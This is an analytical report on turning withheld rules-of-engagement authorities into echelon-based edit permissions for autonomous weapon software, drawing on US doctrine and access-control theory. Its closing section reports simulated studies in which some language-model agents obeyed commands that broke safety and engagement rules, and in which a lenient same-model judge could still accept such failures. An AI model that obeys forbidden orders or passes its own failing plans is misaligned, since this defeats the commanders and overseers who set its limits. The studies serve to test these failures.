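# Software Edit Permissions for Autonomous Weapons, Modelled on Withheld Rules-of-Engagement Authority

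## What does it mean to withhold an engagement authority, and what would it mean to lock a setting?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are the orders that set out when, where, against whom and how a military force may use force. A president or defence minister approves the broadest rules. Each echelon below (a level of command, such as a company, battalion, brigade, joint task force or theatre command) works within those rules and may add its own. A decision that a higher echelon keeps for itself is a withheld authority, and a unit that wants to take that step has to send a request and wait for the answer. A decision that it hands down, sometimes as far as a company commander, is a delegated authority, which the lower commander can use without asking until the higher echelon takes it back.

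Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its software holds settings such as the area it may search, the classes of target it may attack and the time after which it must stop. A commander can control these settings by giving orders to the weapon's operators. The software could also directly enforce the commander's limits on who may change them. For example, it could let a company shorten the time limit but let only a theatre headquarters add a class of target. No armed force has published a complete scheme for these permissions. The rules-of-engagement (ROE) system that such a scheme would copy is much better documented, at least for the United States.

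### Why higher commanders keep some decisions

*Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the 2020 operational law handbook for US military lawyers, gives a detailed unclassified account of the US system. It divides the purposes of ROE into policy, operational and legal, and a reason for withholding authority can come from any of the three.

On the policy side, a government may rule out certain targets or weapons because of world opinion, the host country's law, or the terms on which that country accepts foreign troops. A platoon leader cannot weigh most of these factors. The people who know about the negotiations are in the capital, so the decision is made there.

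The main operational reason to withhold an engagement authority is the risk of escalation. The chapter describes the risk that US action might push a potential opponent into what the opponent regards as self-defence. A battalion being watched from a hilltop may see good sense in a strike, but a headquarters that knows whose soldiers are on the hill may judge it very differently. ROE also mark the scope of a mission. Troops abroad on a training exercise, for example, may be allowed to use force only in self-defence, which reminds everyone that they are there to train.

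ROE may also serve legal purposes. They may be stricter than the law requires, and commanders may use them to reinforce duties under the law of armed conflict, such as sparing religious and cultural property or minimising injury to civilians. Sometimes the limit comes from outside the armed forces. The chapter cites the UN Security Council resolutions on Haiti, Bosnia and Libya, each of which defined how much force the mission could use.

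Scarcity of weapons is a fourth reason to withhold authority, though the chapter does not list it. Suppose six brigades want the same forty long-range missiles. No brigade commander can see all six requests, so someone above them has to choose. This reason has little to do with whether any one strike is lawful or wise, and it disappears when the next shipment arrives. A policy restriction lasts until the policy changes, which may take years or only hours. The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes* describes one such change, a directive that loosened executive oversight of US airstrikes abroad and widened the range of people forces could target.

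### The Standing Rules of Engagement

The Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE) are the common template for US forces. The Secretary of Defense approves them and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issues them. The text dates from June 2005 and was still current when the 2020 handbook appeared. Much of it is secret, but the main instruction is readable in a partly redacted copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released after a Freedom of Information request. The SROE apply to operations outside US territory and to air and maritime defence of the homeland. They treat force used in self-defence very differently from force used to accomplish a mission.

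For mission accomplishment, the SROE works mainly through supplemental measures, which are added rules that each permit or restrict a particular tactic, weapon or target. An enclosure to the SROE lists them in tables, with separate appendices for maritime, air, land and space operations and message formats for requesting a measure. *Rules of Engagement* divides the tables into three groups by who may put a measure into effect.

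| Who may adopt the measure | What the measure does | Position before anyone adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| President or Secretary of Defense | Generally permits a particular operation, tactic or weapon | Units generally may not use it |
| Combatant commander (the senior officer in charge of a theatre or a worldwide function) | Generally permits a particular operation, tactic or weapon | Units generally may not use it |
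| Subordinate commanders, unless a higher authority withholds the power | Restricts a particular operation, tactic or weapon | Units generally may use it |

A measure at the top level therefore authorizes something commanders could not otherwise do, while a measure at a lower level restricts something they could. The vocabulary is confusing because the 2005 instruction calls the SROE as a whole "permissive in nature", while the handbook uses "permissive" for the measures at the top. Both usages are correct. The SROE as a whole are permissive because commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs approval from the Secretary or a combatant commander, or unless someone has adopted a measure against it. The measures at the top are permissive because they grant that approval.

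Suppose the Secretary has reserved the use of a particular loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target. A brigade that wants to use it sends a request through the combatant commander and the Chairman to the Secretary, who adopts a measure permitting it for that operation. In the same week, the brigade commander is worried about a town on the edge of the sector and forbids mortar fire within a kilometre of it after dark. The commander needs nobody's approval for that restriction. A battalion in the brigade has to obey it and may add a tighter one.

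The higher commander can also take back what the tables normally delegate. Read literally, this means withholding the power to *restrict*. For example, a corps whose plan depends on mortar support may not want each brigade deciding separately when the mortars stop firing.

The released instruction has two types of supplemental measure, while the handbook has three groups. Measures 001 to 099 specify actions that need the Secretary's approval, and measures 100 to 599 let commanders limit the use of force. The difference seems mostly organisational, since the instruction states elsewhere that some weapons and tactics need a combatant commander's approval. In both documents, the important distinction is between measures that permit actions and measures that restrict them.

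Two further rules in the instruction affect any attempt to put this into software. First, commanders at every level write ROE for their own missions, but those ROE must comply with the ROE of senior commanders, so a subordinate can be stricter than the commander above but never looser. Second, a commander who tightens rules that the Secretary approved must notify the Secretary, through the Chairman, as soon as practicable. A Secretary who has decided on a certain level of force has an interest in knowing that units in the field are using less.

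The power to declare a force hostile shows how much can depend on a single withheld decision. Normally US troops may fire on someone because of what that person does. Once the appropriate authority has declared a group hostile, troops may attack its members because they belong to it, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight because of wounds or sickness. The SROE limit who can make that declaration, but the handbook does not reproduce the appendix that sets those limits. For an autonomous weapon, the equivalent would be adding a class of target to the list it searches for, and it is hard to think of a setting with larger consequences.

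### Self-defence sits outside the measures

Supplemental measures concern the mission. They never limit a commander's right to defend the unit, which the SROE also make an obligation. Commanders may use force in self-defence in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or others under their protection, including force that directly obstructs the mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not have to mean immediate. Anyone at any level of command may judge whether the threat is imminent, based on all the facts known at the time.

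The response may be heavier than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not go beyond what is needed to respond decisively. Troops should try to calm the situation if time allows, though they do not have to.

Some authorities are withheld even in self-defence. A unit commander may limit its members' individual self-defence, because each soldier's self-defence is considered part of the unit's. Only the President or the Secretary may authorise collective self-defence, meaning the defence of designated foreign forces or foreign nationals. However, no higher commander can withhold unit self-defence.

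The analogy between ROE and software is weakest in self-defence. Supplemental measures don't limit a commander's response to an attack, because the rules exempt self-defence and the commander can see the attack. A software limit has no such exception unless an engineer writes one. If headquarters has barred a weapon from attacking armoured vehicles, it can't attack one even when that vehicle is firing at the weapon's own unit. Writing the exception is not easy, because the software must either distinguish self-defence from the mission or accept a commander's word for it. *Rules of Engagement* warns lawyers that the line between the two is not always clear and can shift with the level of command, the array of forces and the circumstances on the ground, so software would probably have trouble distinguishing them from sensor data too.

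### Systems that start from no

The SROE start from a general permission, so a commander may generally use a weapon or tactic that the rules do not mention. The second half of the same 2005 instruction contains the Standing Rules for the Use of Force (SRUF), which take the opposite approach for operations at home. They cover military support to civil authorities, defence of US territory on land, and law enforcement and security duties at military installations. Under the SRUF, a commander needs the Secretary's approval to use any weapon or tactic that the rules do not already approve.

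People often describe NATO's system as closer to the second pattern, with measures barred until the alliance's political authorities authorise them. That is plausible because every member has to be able to defend the rules at home, but there is little public documentation, so the description calls for some caution. The other common reference is the *Rules of Engagement Handbook*, published in 2009 by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo. It gives forces from different countries a shared framework covering self-defence, detention and the use of particular weapons. The US handbook recommends it for multinational exercises. The staff drafts the exercise rules, each country's legal and political advisers review each rule, and the result is a matrix showing where the countries agree and disagree.

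National rules often differ on self-defence. When US forces serve in a multinational force, they follow its ROE for the mission if the Secretary of Defense has ordered it, and the SROE otherwise. They refer apparent conflicts over self-defence up the US chain of command and follow US rules until these are resolved. Two contingents with the same weapon on the same mission could therefore need different settings.

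A setting that nobody has considered is open if the system allows every edit not expressly withheld, and locked if it forbids every edit not expressly allowed. Software gains new settings with every update, often faster than anyone can revise an instruction (the SROE went at least fifteen years without a replacement), so this default is likely to decide many cases.

### Three terms from the control of fire

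Some withheld authorities already resemble settings. The clearest example is weapons control status, a graded order used mainly in air defence. Under *weapons hold*, crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under *weapons tight*, they fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The grades differ in how certain the crew must be before firing, and a higher headquarters usually picks the grade.

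Collateral damage estimation is a standard method for estimating the risk a strike poses to civilians and civilian property. In the US version, analysts work through up to five levels, refining the estimate with details such as the choice of weapon and fuze. They estimate casualties only at the fifth level. The result helps determine who must approve the strike.

That person is the target engagement authority, the commander entitled to approve a given strike. Who holds that authority can change within a day. A brigade commander may be able to approve a strike on a building next to a school at midnight, while the same strike at noon needs a general's approval because the estimate of civilian harm is higher when children are there. Authority over a strike depends on facts about the strike as well as the rank of the person asking, which is a problem for software that checks only rank.

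### What a lock would add to an order

A parameter is a setting in a weapon's software that shapes what the weapon may do, such as the permitted area or the time limit. A ceiling is the most permissive value that an echelon lets those below it set. A lock stops a user from moving a parameter past the ceiling, and an unlock raises or removes the ceiling.

Software also needs a way to check who is making a request. The usual method is role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. At a supermarket till, for example, a cashier can refund up to 50 pounds. The till blocks larger refunds until a supervisor swipes a card, and only the store manager can raise the limit to 100 pounds. The refund limit is the parameter, 50 pounds is the ceiling, and the block is the lock. When the supervisor goes on holiday, a replacement gets the supervisor's role for a fortnight,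 and nobody has to reprogram the till. In a weapon, the roles would be posts such as company commander or battalion commander, and a permission table would list what each may do.

An order and a lock fail in different ways. An air defence crew on weapons hold can still fire. Training, discipline and the prospect of a court martial restrain the crew, but these fail if the crew never received the order or misheard it. A lock works even if the crew never heard the order, as long as the software works, the right person is logged in and the permission table is correct. Mistakes are still possible, but more of them occur earlier and further from the front, when someone fills in the table.

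Locks can also cover only part of what ROE cover. A machine can compare its position with the coordinates of a boundary on a map. Judging hostile intent under the SROE requires an assessment of all the facts and circumstances, which does not reduce to a number in the same way. An engineer could lock the parameters surrounding such a judgement (which targets, which streets, for how long), but the judgement itself would still be left to people and orders.

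At least some US weapons currently have a withheld authority but no lock. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that the military fields some weapons with full autonomous capability as semi-autonomous, and that only doctrine and policy keep them in that category.

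### What US policy asks of commanders and operators

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the official text of Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that the core of the policy stayed the same. The directive applies to armed platforms with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including crewed and remotely operated ones, but not to cyber weapons.

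Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* quotes the directive's best-known requirement, that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes a separate requirement that anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the applicable ROE. This requirement links the directive to withheld authority, because a battalion commander who uses an autonomous weapon in a way that the theatre commander has reserved breaks the directive as well as the ROE. But the duty rests on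 the commander, and the requirement does not oblige the weapon to refuse.

Other provisions relate more directly to software. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and that testing must show the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The directive also requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions, and otherwise to stop or request further input. Time and area are parameters in the sense used here, so the policy already assumes that someone sets them, but it does not divide that power among echelons.

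The rules on senior review in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* come nearest to a ceiling on edits in the field. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. On a natural reading, this limits every edit that a commander in the field could make. A brigade could not, for example, use the settings menu to turn an anti-ship weapon into an anti-vehicle weapon. It is unclear what "substantially" covers, because a software setting can move in small steps and the rule does not say which step counts as a modification. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise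 autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through review, so past practice offers little guidance.

The 2023 text may not last, because on 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle before. One of the memorandum's stated aims is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That aim could support locking settings by echelon, but the memorandum does not mention such locks, and the phrase would also fit much weaker arrangements.

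A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Secretary with concerns about a rapid update. The letter asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. In the summer a Senate committee approved a bill that would put human judgement, supervision and record-keeping into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports the vote and notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" still has no clear definition.

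The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. In late July, Tan described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. Unless a replacement is confirmed, the January 2023 text is the one to work from.

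## How would a list of withheld authorities become a table of edit permissions?

A list of withheld authorities pairs decisions with commanders. It might reserve strikes across a border to the theatre commander and strikes near a certain town to the brigade commander. To turn the list into a permission table, someone must also work out which weapon setting each decision affects, which values of that setting the authority covers, and what each echelon may do to those values. Much of this work is clerical, but some of it requires choices that a written order leaves open.

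The loitering munition in the examples below is fictional, and so are its numbers.

### From a rule to a row

Some sample ROE have blanks for the drafter to fill in, and a blank for a range in metres is already close to a parameter. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) puts the word SPECIFY in many of its sample rules, and the drafter replaces it with a range, a weapon type, a nationality or a kind of conduct. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, notes in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021) that the NATO and EU collections of sample rules have the same blanks under another label.

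Even with the blanks filled in, the rules would need more detail before software could apply them, because ROE mostly regulate the effects and use of a weapon and leave its operation to the crew. Boddens Hosang gives the example of a directive against unobserved indirect fire, meaning artillery fire at a target that no friendly observer can see. The directive does not explain how observers should contact the guns or how the crew should aim. A munition's software needs a condition it can compute, so "unobserved" might become "no person has confirmed this target in the last 15 minutes", and whoever picks that reading makes a decision that the directive's author did not make. Boddens Hosang argues that the classic ROE system can cope with autonomous weapons, but that states may eventually need rules for particular weapons in place of rules for their operators. Such rules could take the form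 of a permission table.

Military staffs already keep documents close to such a table. *Authorities* (2016), an advice paper from the US Joint Staff's training directorate (J7), recommends matrices that track which commander approves what, as a supplement to legal advice and not a replacement for it. A staff officer can ask a lawyer about an ambiguous cell, but software applies whatever the cell contains.

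The same paper distinguishes what a commander can do, which comes from the ROE, from what the commander should do, which comes from the superior's guidance and intent. A permission table can hold only the limits on what the commander can do. For example, it might allow a battalion to let its munitions fly for 15 minutes without a fresh human confirmation, but 15 minutes could still be a bad choice on a night when refugees are on the road.

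### Four rights over one setting

The word "withheld" can refer to several different arrangements. The fictional munition must break off once a set number of minutes has passed since a person last confirmed its target. A commander could have any of four rights over this limit: to view it, to set it within a range, to change the range, and to pass these rights down. One possible division of these rights follows.

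| Role | View the limit | Set it within the range | Change the range for units below | Pass rights down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force commander | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brigade commander | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Battalion commander | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company commander | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The top two rows each have a "no", so even the most senior people do not hold every right. A task force commander has good reason to limit what any company may do, but little reason to set the timer on one company's munition.

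US practice already separates using an authority from changing its limits. According to *Rules of Engagement*, commanders sometimes restrict lower levels' ability to modify ROE while leaving them free to use force under the existing rules. In the table, that would be a "yes" in the second column and a "no" in the third.

The right to delegate an authority is also legally separate from the authority itself. As Joint Staff J7 explain, a US combatant commander holds a broad command authority over assigned forces that nobody can delegate. The commander may delegate a narrower part of it, called operational control. Operational control includes tactical control, the local direction of movements, which may be delegated further down. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, an area air defence commander can delegate regional or sector air defence authority to an air battle manager aboard a radar aircraft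 or to other "specially trained and designated personnel", so training matters as well as rank.

The right to view a setting needs its own column. A company that cannot set its timer above 10 minutes has to know which headquarters imposed the limit so that it can send its request to the right place. Cole and colleagues consider it less important for a multinational force to agree on every rule than for its commander to be told what each nation's rules are. But actual ROE are usually secret, and an enemy who captured a terminal and saw that a class of vehicle was barred from attack might start driving that vehicle.

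### The lowest ceiling wins

Minutes have an order, and fewer minutes are stricter. For any parameter like this, one rule covers the whole chain of command: a unit's effective ceiling is the lowest ceiling that any echelon at or above it has set. If c(e) is the ceiling set by echelon e, then the effective ceiling for unit u is

C(u) = the minimum of c(e), taken over u and every echelon above u.

The calculation excludes any echelon that has entered no value. If an operator asks for v minutes, the weapon uses the smaller of v and C(u).

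Suppose the task force has set 30 minutes, the brigade 20 and Battalion A 15. Battalion B belongs to the same brigade and has set nothing of its own.

| Event | Task force | Brigade | Battalion A | Effective for A | Effective for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 30 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Brigade raises its ceiling | 30 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Task force cuts its ceiling | 10 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
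| Task force restores its ceiling | 30 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 25 |

Raising the brigade's ceiling to 25 minutes changes nothing for Battalion A, because its own ceiling of 15 still applies. Battalion B gains five minutes, perhaps without having asked. Cutting the task force's ceiling to 10 brings everyone down to 10 without anyone in the brigade having to act.

This arithmetic matches the US requirement that each commander's ROE comply with those of senior commanders. A battalion can enter 500, but the result can't exceed the task force's number because the calculation takes the lowest entry.

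In the last row of the table, Battalion A returns to 15 because the software was designed to keep the lower entries while the cut was in force. If the cut had overwritten them, both battalions would have stayed at 10 until the brigade, and then Battalion A, raised their own numbers again. Keeping the entries is quicker, but it revives limits that the people who set them may have forgotten.

The minimum is the same whatever order the entries arrive in, so two headquarters can change their ceilings at the same time without coordinating. But the weapon needs the latest entry from each. Paper ROE have the same problem, and *Rules of Engagement* offers simple solutions. A unit can print new pocket cards in a different colour and destroy the old ones, or put an "as of" date on every card, and headquarters number their ROE messages so that only the current one is in use. A permission table would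 need a version number that the munition checks before launch, though a munition already in the air and out of contact is a harder case.

The minimum should cover only the ceilings set in the unit's own chain of command. If a coalition took the lowest ceiling across all its members, the most cautious country would set the limit for everyone. Cole and colleagues warn against this when they advise nations to negotiate over their differences and avoid ROE that reflect "the lowest common denominator". A contingent in a coalition answers to both its own capital and the force commander, so its minimum would include the ceilings set by both.

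For some parameters, a higher figure is stricter. If the munition must reach a minimum confidence that an object is a tank before it attacks, a minimum of 95 per cent is stricter than one of 80 per cent. The strictest figure in the chain still applies, which in these cases is the highest.

### Areas, targets and no-strike lists

Map areas and lists of target classes cannot be compared as single numbers, so the software can use set intersection, which keeps only what every echelon has allowed. For no-strike lists, which name objects that nobody may attack, the software takes the union, so that an object on any echelon's list is protected.

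| Echelon | Permitted area | Target classes | No-strike list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force | The whole valley | Tanks, artillery, radars, trucks | Hospital, dam |
| Brigade | East of the river | Tanks, artillery, radars | School |
| Battalion | North of the road | Tanks, artillery, trucks | Pumping station |
| Result for the battalion | The valley's north-eastern corner | Tanks, artillery | All four sites |

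The munition may attack a tank or a gun in the north-eastern corner unless the target is at one of the four sites. The battalion's entry for trucks has no effect, because the brigade left trucks out. The battalion can add a pumping station to the protected sites but cannot remove the hospital.

The labels could cause more trouble than the logic. If the brigade writes "armoured vehicles" and the battalion writes "tanks", a plain comparison finds no match and the munition has no permitted targets. The echelons need a shared vocabulary in which tanks count as a kind of armoured vehicle, and someone has to revise it whenever an update enables the weapon to recognise something new.

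Intersections can also be empty by accident. Suppose the brigade has moved its boundary and now permits only the east bank, while the battalion's entry from last week still permits only the west. Each entry is reasonable, but together they forbid everything. This failure is fairly safe unless the battalion was relying on the munition for protection. An operator who can see all the entries will quickly find the cause.

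### What an empty cell means

In a permission table, the reserved US measures become default-deny because they permit something that was barred. Each setting is blocked until the holder of the authority allows it. The delegated measures only restrict, so they become default-allow, with each setting allowed until a commander blocks it.

Reserved and delegated settings both fit the ceiling formula and differ only in the starting entry. For a reserved setting, the top echelon's ceiling starts at zero, or at the empty set for a list of targets, which forces the same ceiling on everyone below. For a delegated setting, the cells start blank, and the limit is whatever the weapon can do within its approval. When the Secretary grants a reserved measure, the top entry rises, and every unit below receives the permission unless a lower ceiling blocks it.

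A grant of this kind should carry limits. In the Sanremo system, a drafter can mark a rule as retained by a named commander, so nobody may use it without that commander's positive approval. Cole and colleagues allow the approval to cover a single case, or a set period, area or mission. A software unlock would need the same fields, most importantly an expiry time. Without one, a setting opened for a single night's operation stays open until somebody closes it.

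The Sanremo handbook takes a "restrictive" approach. If the ROE do not address a measure, commanders must assume they have no authority for it beyond individual and unit self-defence. The exceptions are freedoms of navigation and overflight, such as the right of innocent passage through another state's waters, which need no rule unless someone wants to limit them. The US system also mixes the two defaults. Whoever writes the table would therefore need to choose a default for each row and decide separately how to treat rows that nobody has classified.

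Classifying the rows would take more than copying them from the US instruction, because its passages appear to conflict on the numbering. The main text lets commanders use measures 100 to 599, but the enclosure on supplemental measures gives their range as 200 to 699. The enclosure on the ROE process lists measures 001 to 199 as needing approval from the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander. Measures 100 to 199 therefore look delegated in one passage and reserved in another. Most likely, combatant commanders hold the authority to approve them, and a lawyer with the secret annexes could settle the question in a few minutes. But a programmer working from the main text alone would have made a hundred rows editable that should have started locked.

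*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic reason for default-deny. A mistake in a system that explicitly grants access tends to cause a refusal, which the user soon reports, while a mistake in one that explicitly excludes people tends to let someone in and can go unnoticed for years. The argument also holds for weapons, though the user wrongly refused may be a unit under fire. It seems strongest for settings with large and irreversible effects, such as a new class of target, and weakest for settings that a unit needs to change at short notice and that can do little harm.

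### Who may tighten and who may loosen

The ceiling formula suggests a rule for edits under which anyone may tighten a ceiling but only its holder may loosen it. ROE practice firmly supports half of this rule. Cole and colleagues write that commanders may restrict the use of issued measures but cannot authorise their forces to exceed them. Similarly, the U.S. Air Force's munitions manual allows local supplements to be more restrictive than the manual but never less restrictive.

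The claim that anyone may tighten the rules is less well supported. Under the same manual, a major command can add a supplement without approval from the responsible headquarters office, but units below it must coordinate with it, even if they only want stricter rules. In US operations, any commander who restricts ROE that the Secretary approved must notify the Secretary.

Software could send that notice automatically, but if forty companies each shortened a time limit twice a day, the Secretary's office would receive 560 notices a week and would presumably stop reading them. The four rights offer a way to reduce the number. A company that picks 12 minutes under a 15-minute ceiling has used its authority without restricting anyone else's rules, so it would not need to send a notice. A brigade that lowers the ceiling for all its battalions has arguably restricted their rules, and it should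 notify the Secretary if the Secretary approved the old ceiling. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon's lawyers would draw the line there, because the 2005 instruction addresses orders, not settings.

A harder problem is that, under the formula, the battalion's 15 binds even when the task force commander wants the battalion to use 25. In an army the commander can order the battalion to raise its number, and US rules also let a higher authority withhold the power to restrict. The software equivalent would be a floor, a value below which lower echelons may not push the ceiling. The highest floor in the chain applies, and units choose a value between floor and ceiling. The two conflict if, for instance, the task force requires at least 5 minutes to make a planned strike work and the theatre commander, worried about civilians, cuts everyone to 3. Letting the ceiling take precedence looks like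 the better default, since the usual result is a missed strike rather than an unwanted one. Either way, the rule "only the holder may loosen" has to become "only the holder, or someone above the holder, may loosen".

Some parameters have no restrictive direction. A munition that loses contact could fly home, crash in open ground or circle until the link returns. Flying home takes an armed weapon over friendly troops, crashing leaves a warhead in somebody's field, and circling prolongs the time in which something can go wrong. Fuze delay also involves a trade-off, because a warhead that bursts inside a building throws fewer fragments into the street but does more harm to the people indoors. If two echelons disagree about settings like these, taking the minimum cannot settle it. The table could let one owner edit the setting and everyone else only view it. It could also record the options each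 echelon permits and allow only those on every list, but if the lists had no option in common, the munition would have no instruction when it needed one.

Even an ordered parameter ranks settings by how readily the weapon uses force, not by how dangerous they are. Raising the required confidence from 80 to 95 per cent makes a wrong attack less likely, but if the munition is protecting a convoy, it also makes a real attacker more likely to get through. A tightening that needs no approval can therefore still lead to deaths, which may be one more reason for a headquarters to want to be told about it.

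### What the theory of access control adds

Computer scientists have studied tables like this since the early 1970s, mostly for offices, banks and hospitals. Ferraiolo and Kuhn, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out role-based access control in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992). Under their rules, a user can act only through a role they are authorised to hold, and can perform only the operations that role allows. In their bank example, a teller enters deposits and an accounting supervisor corrects them afterwards. Both write to the same file, but neither may do the other's job. A permission table can separate setting a timer from changing its upper limit in the same way.

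*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) added hierarchies, in which a senior role inherits every permission of the roles beneath it. Applied to military ranks, inheritance would give the task force commander the right to set the timer on every company's munitions, which the division of rights above deliberately avoids. Private roles, which the paper also describes, would prevent this because their permissions do not pass upwards. The paper also covers constraints such as separation of duties, which prevents one person from controlling both halves of a sensitive transaction. The American national standard that grew out of NIST's work, first issued in 2004, distinguishes static separation, where nobody may hold both of two conflicting roles, from dynamic separation, where a person may hold both but not use them in the same session. Small headquarters would probably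 need the dynamic form, because when the battalion commander is asleep, the deputy may be both the person who asks for a wider limit and the person entitled to approve it.

The right to delegate permissions needs its own theory, because a careless rule lets permissions reach people who should not have them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that, for access systems in general, no procedure can always determine whether some sequence of permitted steps will give someone a right they should not have. The result depends on very flexible rules, including the power to create unlimited new users and objects. A fixed set of echelons is easy to check if each can hand down only the permissions it has, or narrower ones.

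Administrative role-based access control imposes that kind of discipline. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) gives administrators roles separate from those of ordinary users. Each administrative role can assign only people who meet a stated condition, and only to a stated range of roles. For the fictional munition, a brigade staff officer might be able to appoint operators within that brigade's battalions, and only from soldiers who have passed the operator's course. The officer could not appoint anyone in another brigade or create a new role with a higher ceiling. Whoever sits at the top of this arrangement would control the whole table.

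Roles alone cannot express the case of the building next to a school, where the approver changes with the hour, but attribute-based access control can. NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a method that decides each request from the attributes of the person asking, the attributes of the object and the conditions at the time. A rule could give the battalion commander 15 minutes over open country and 3 minutes within 500 metres of a school during the day.

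The drawback is that the answer now depends on data. If the map is missing the school, the battalion still gets its 15 minutes. Permissions also change with place and hour, so a commander planning tomorrow's operation will find it harder to know tonight what a given person may do. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil suggested a compromise in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (2010), in which the role fixes the most a person can do and attributes can only take permissions away. This fits the ceiling model well, since the role sets the limit at 15 minutes, the school reduces it to 3, and no sensor reading or map entry can raise it to 40. It is probably the best available combination for a weapon, because bad data can fail to lower a ceiling but can never raise it above the role's maximum.

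### Recent published designs

A few authors have begun to describe software that encodes military rules or permissions, but none of their designs locks a weapon's settings by echelon. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for example, proposes writing ROE as executable clauses that a legal check applies before the system acts.

The nearest thing to permissions by level of command comes from Brazil. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, describe AI agents that would help the three Brazilian armed forces analyse data and suggest courses of action. They divide the agents' access and autonomy by type of employment:

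- In administrative work the agent can query and combine non-sensitive data such as logistics and maintenance records with the greatest freedom, but its output is limited to reports and analyses.
- In strategic work it sees consolidated intelligence and produces analyses and scenarios, while general officers and the defence ministry decide.
- In operational work it sees command data for a whole theatre and may propose courses of action, subject to the operational commander's approval.
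- In tactical work it may see live sensor data from a particular unit or platform, but it can only raise alerts and make suggestions, and a human keeps direct control of anything that affects a weapon.

The tactical agent may have the most immediate view of the battlefield and some of the least freedom to act on it, which shows why viewing and setting should be separate rights. Braga and colleagues also want every instruction to come from an authenticated source in the chain of command, with a full log. But their levels govern what an AI agent may do, not which human may change a weapon's limits. Braga and colleagues have not built the system, but they propose testing a prototype in a simulated exercise and measuring, among other things, how often hidden malicious instructions succeed and how often humans override its advice.

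*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated system that uses drones, ground vehicles and robots to guard a checkpoint with four gates. An operator types a command in ordinary language. A search module picks the three rules most similar to the command from a set of thirty, and a language model writes a plan based on those rules and each machine's current position. The same model, with different instructions, then checks whether the plan complies. One of the thirty rules, rated critical, is that an operator's instructions cannot override safety or ROE constraints.

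The researchers gave ten commands to each of four small open models, all well behind the best systems available in 2026. They scored the results by a judge's verdict and by a stricter test that required every rule to hold and every required action to happen exactly. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, succeeded on all ten commands by both measures and took an average of about 4.2 seconds to complete a command. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 80 per cent by the judge's verdict and 70 per cent by the strict test. Qwen-2.5-7B came last and scored zero on resistance to forbidden orders, a category in which the other three scored 100 per cent by the judge's verdict.

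Those figures are weak evidence. Ten commands spread over five categories leave an average of two per category, so a score of 100 per cent may mean one success. The same model also wrote the plan and judged it. The most telling case is the order to send every machine to the east gate at once, which breaks a rule that each gate must keep at least one. Some models complied and left the other gates with none. This failed the strict test, but Solanki and colleagues note that the judge could still accept it under its more lenient standard.

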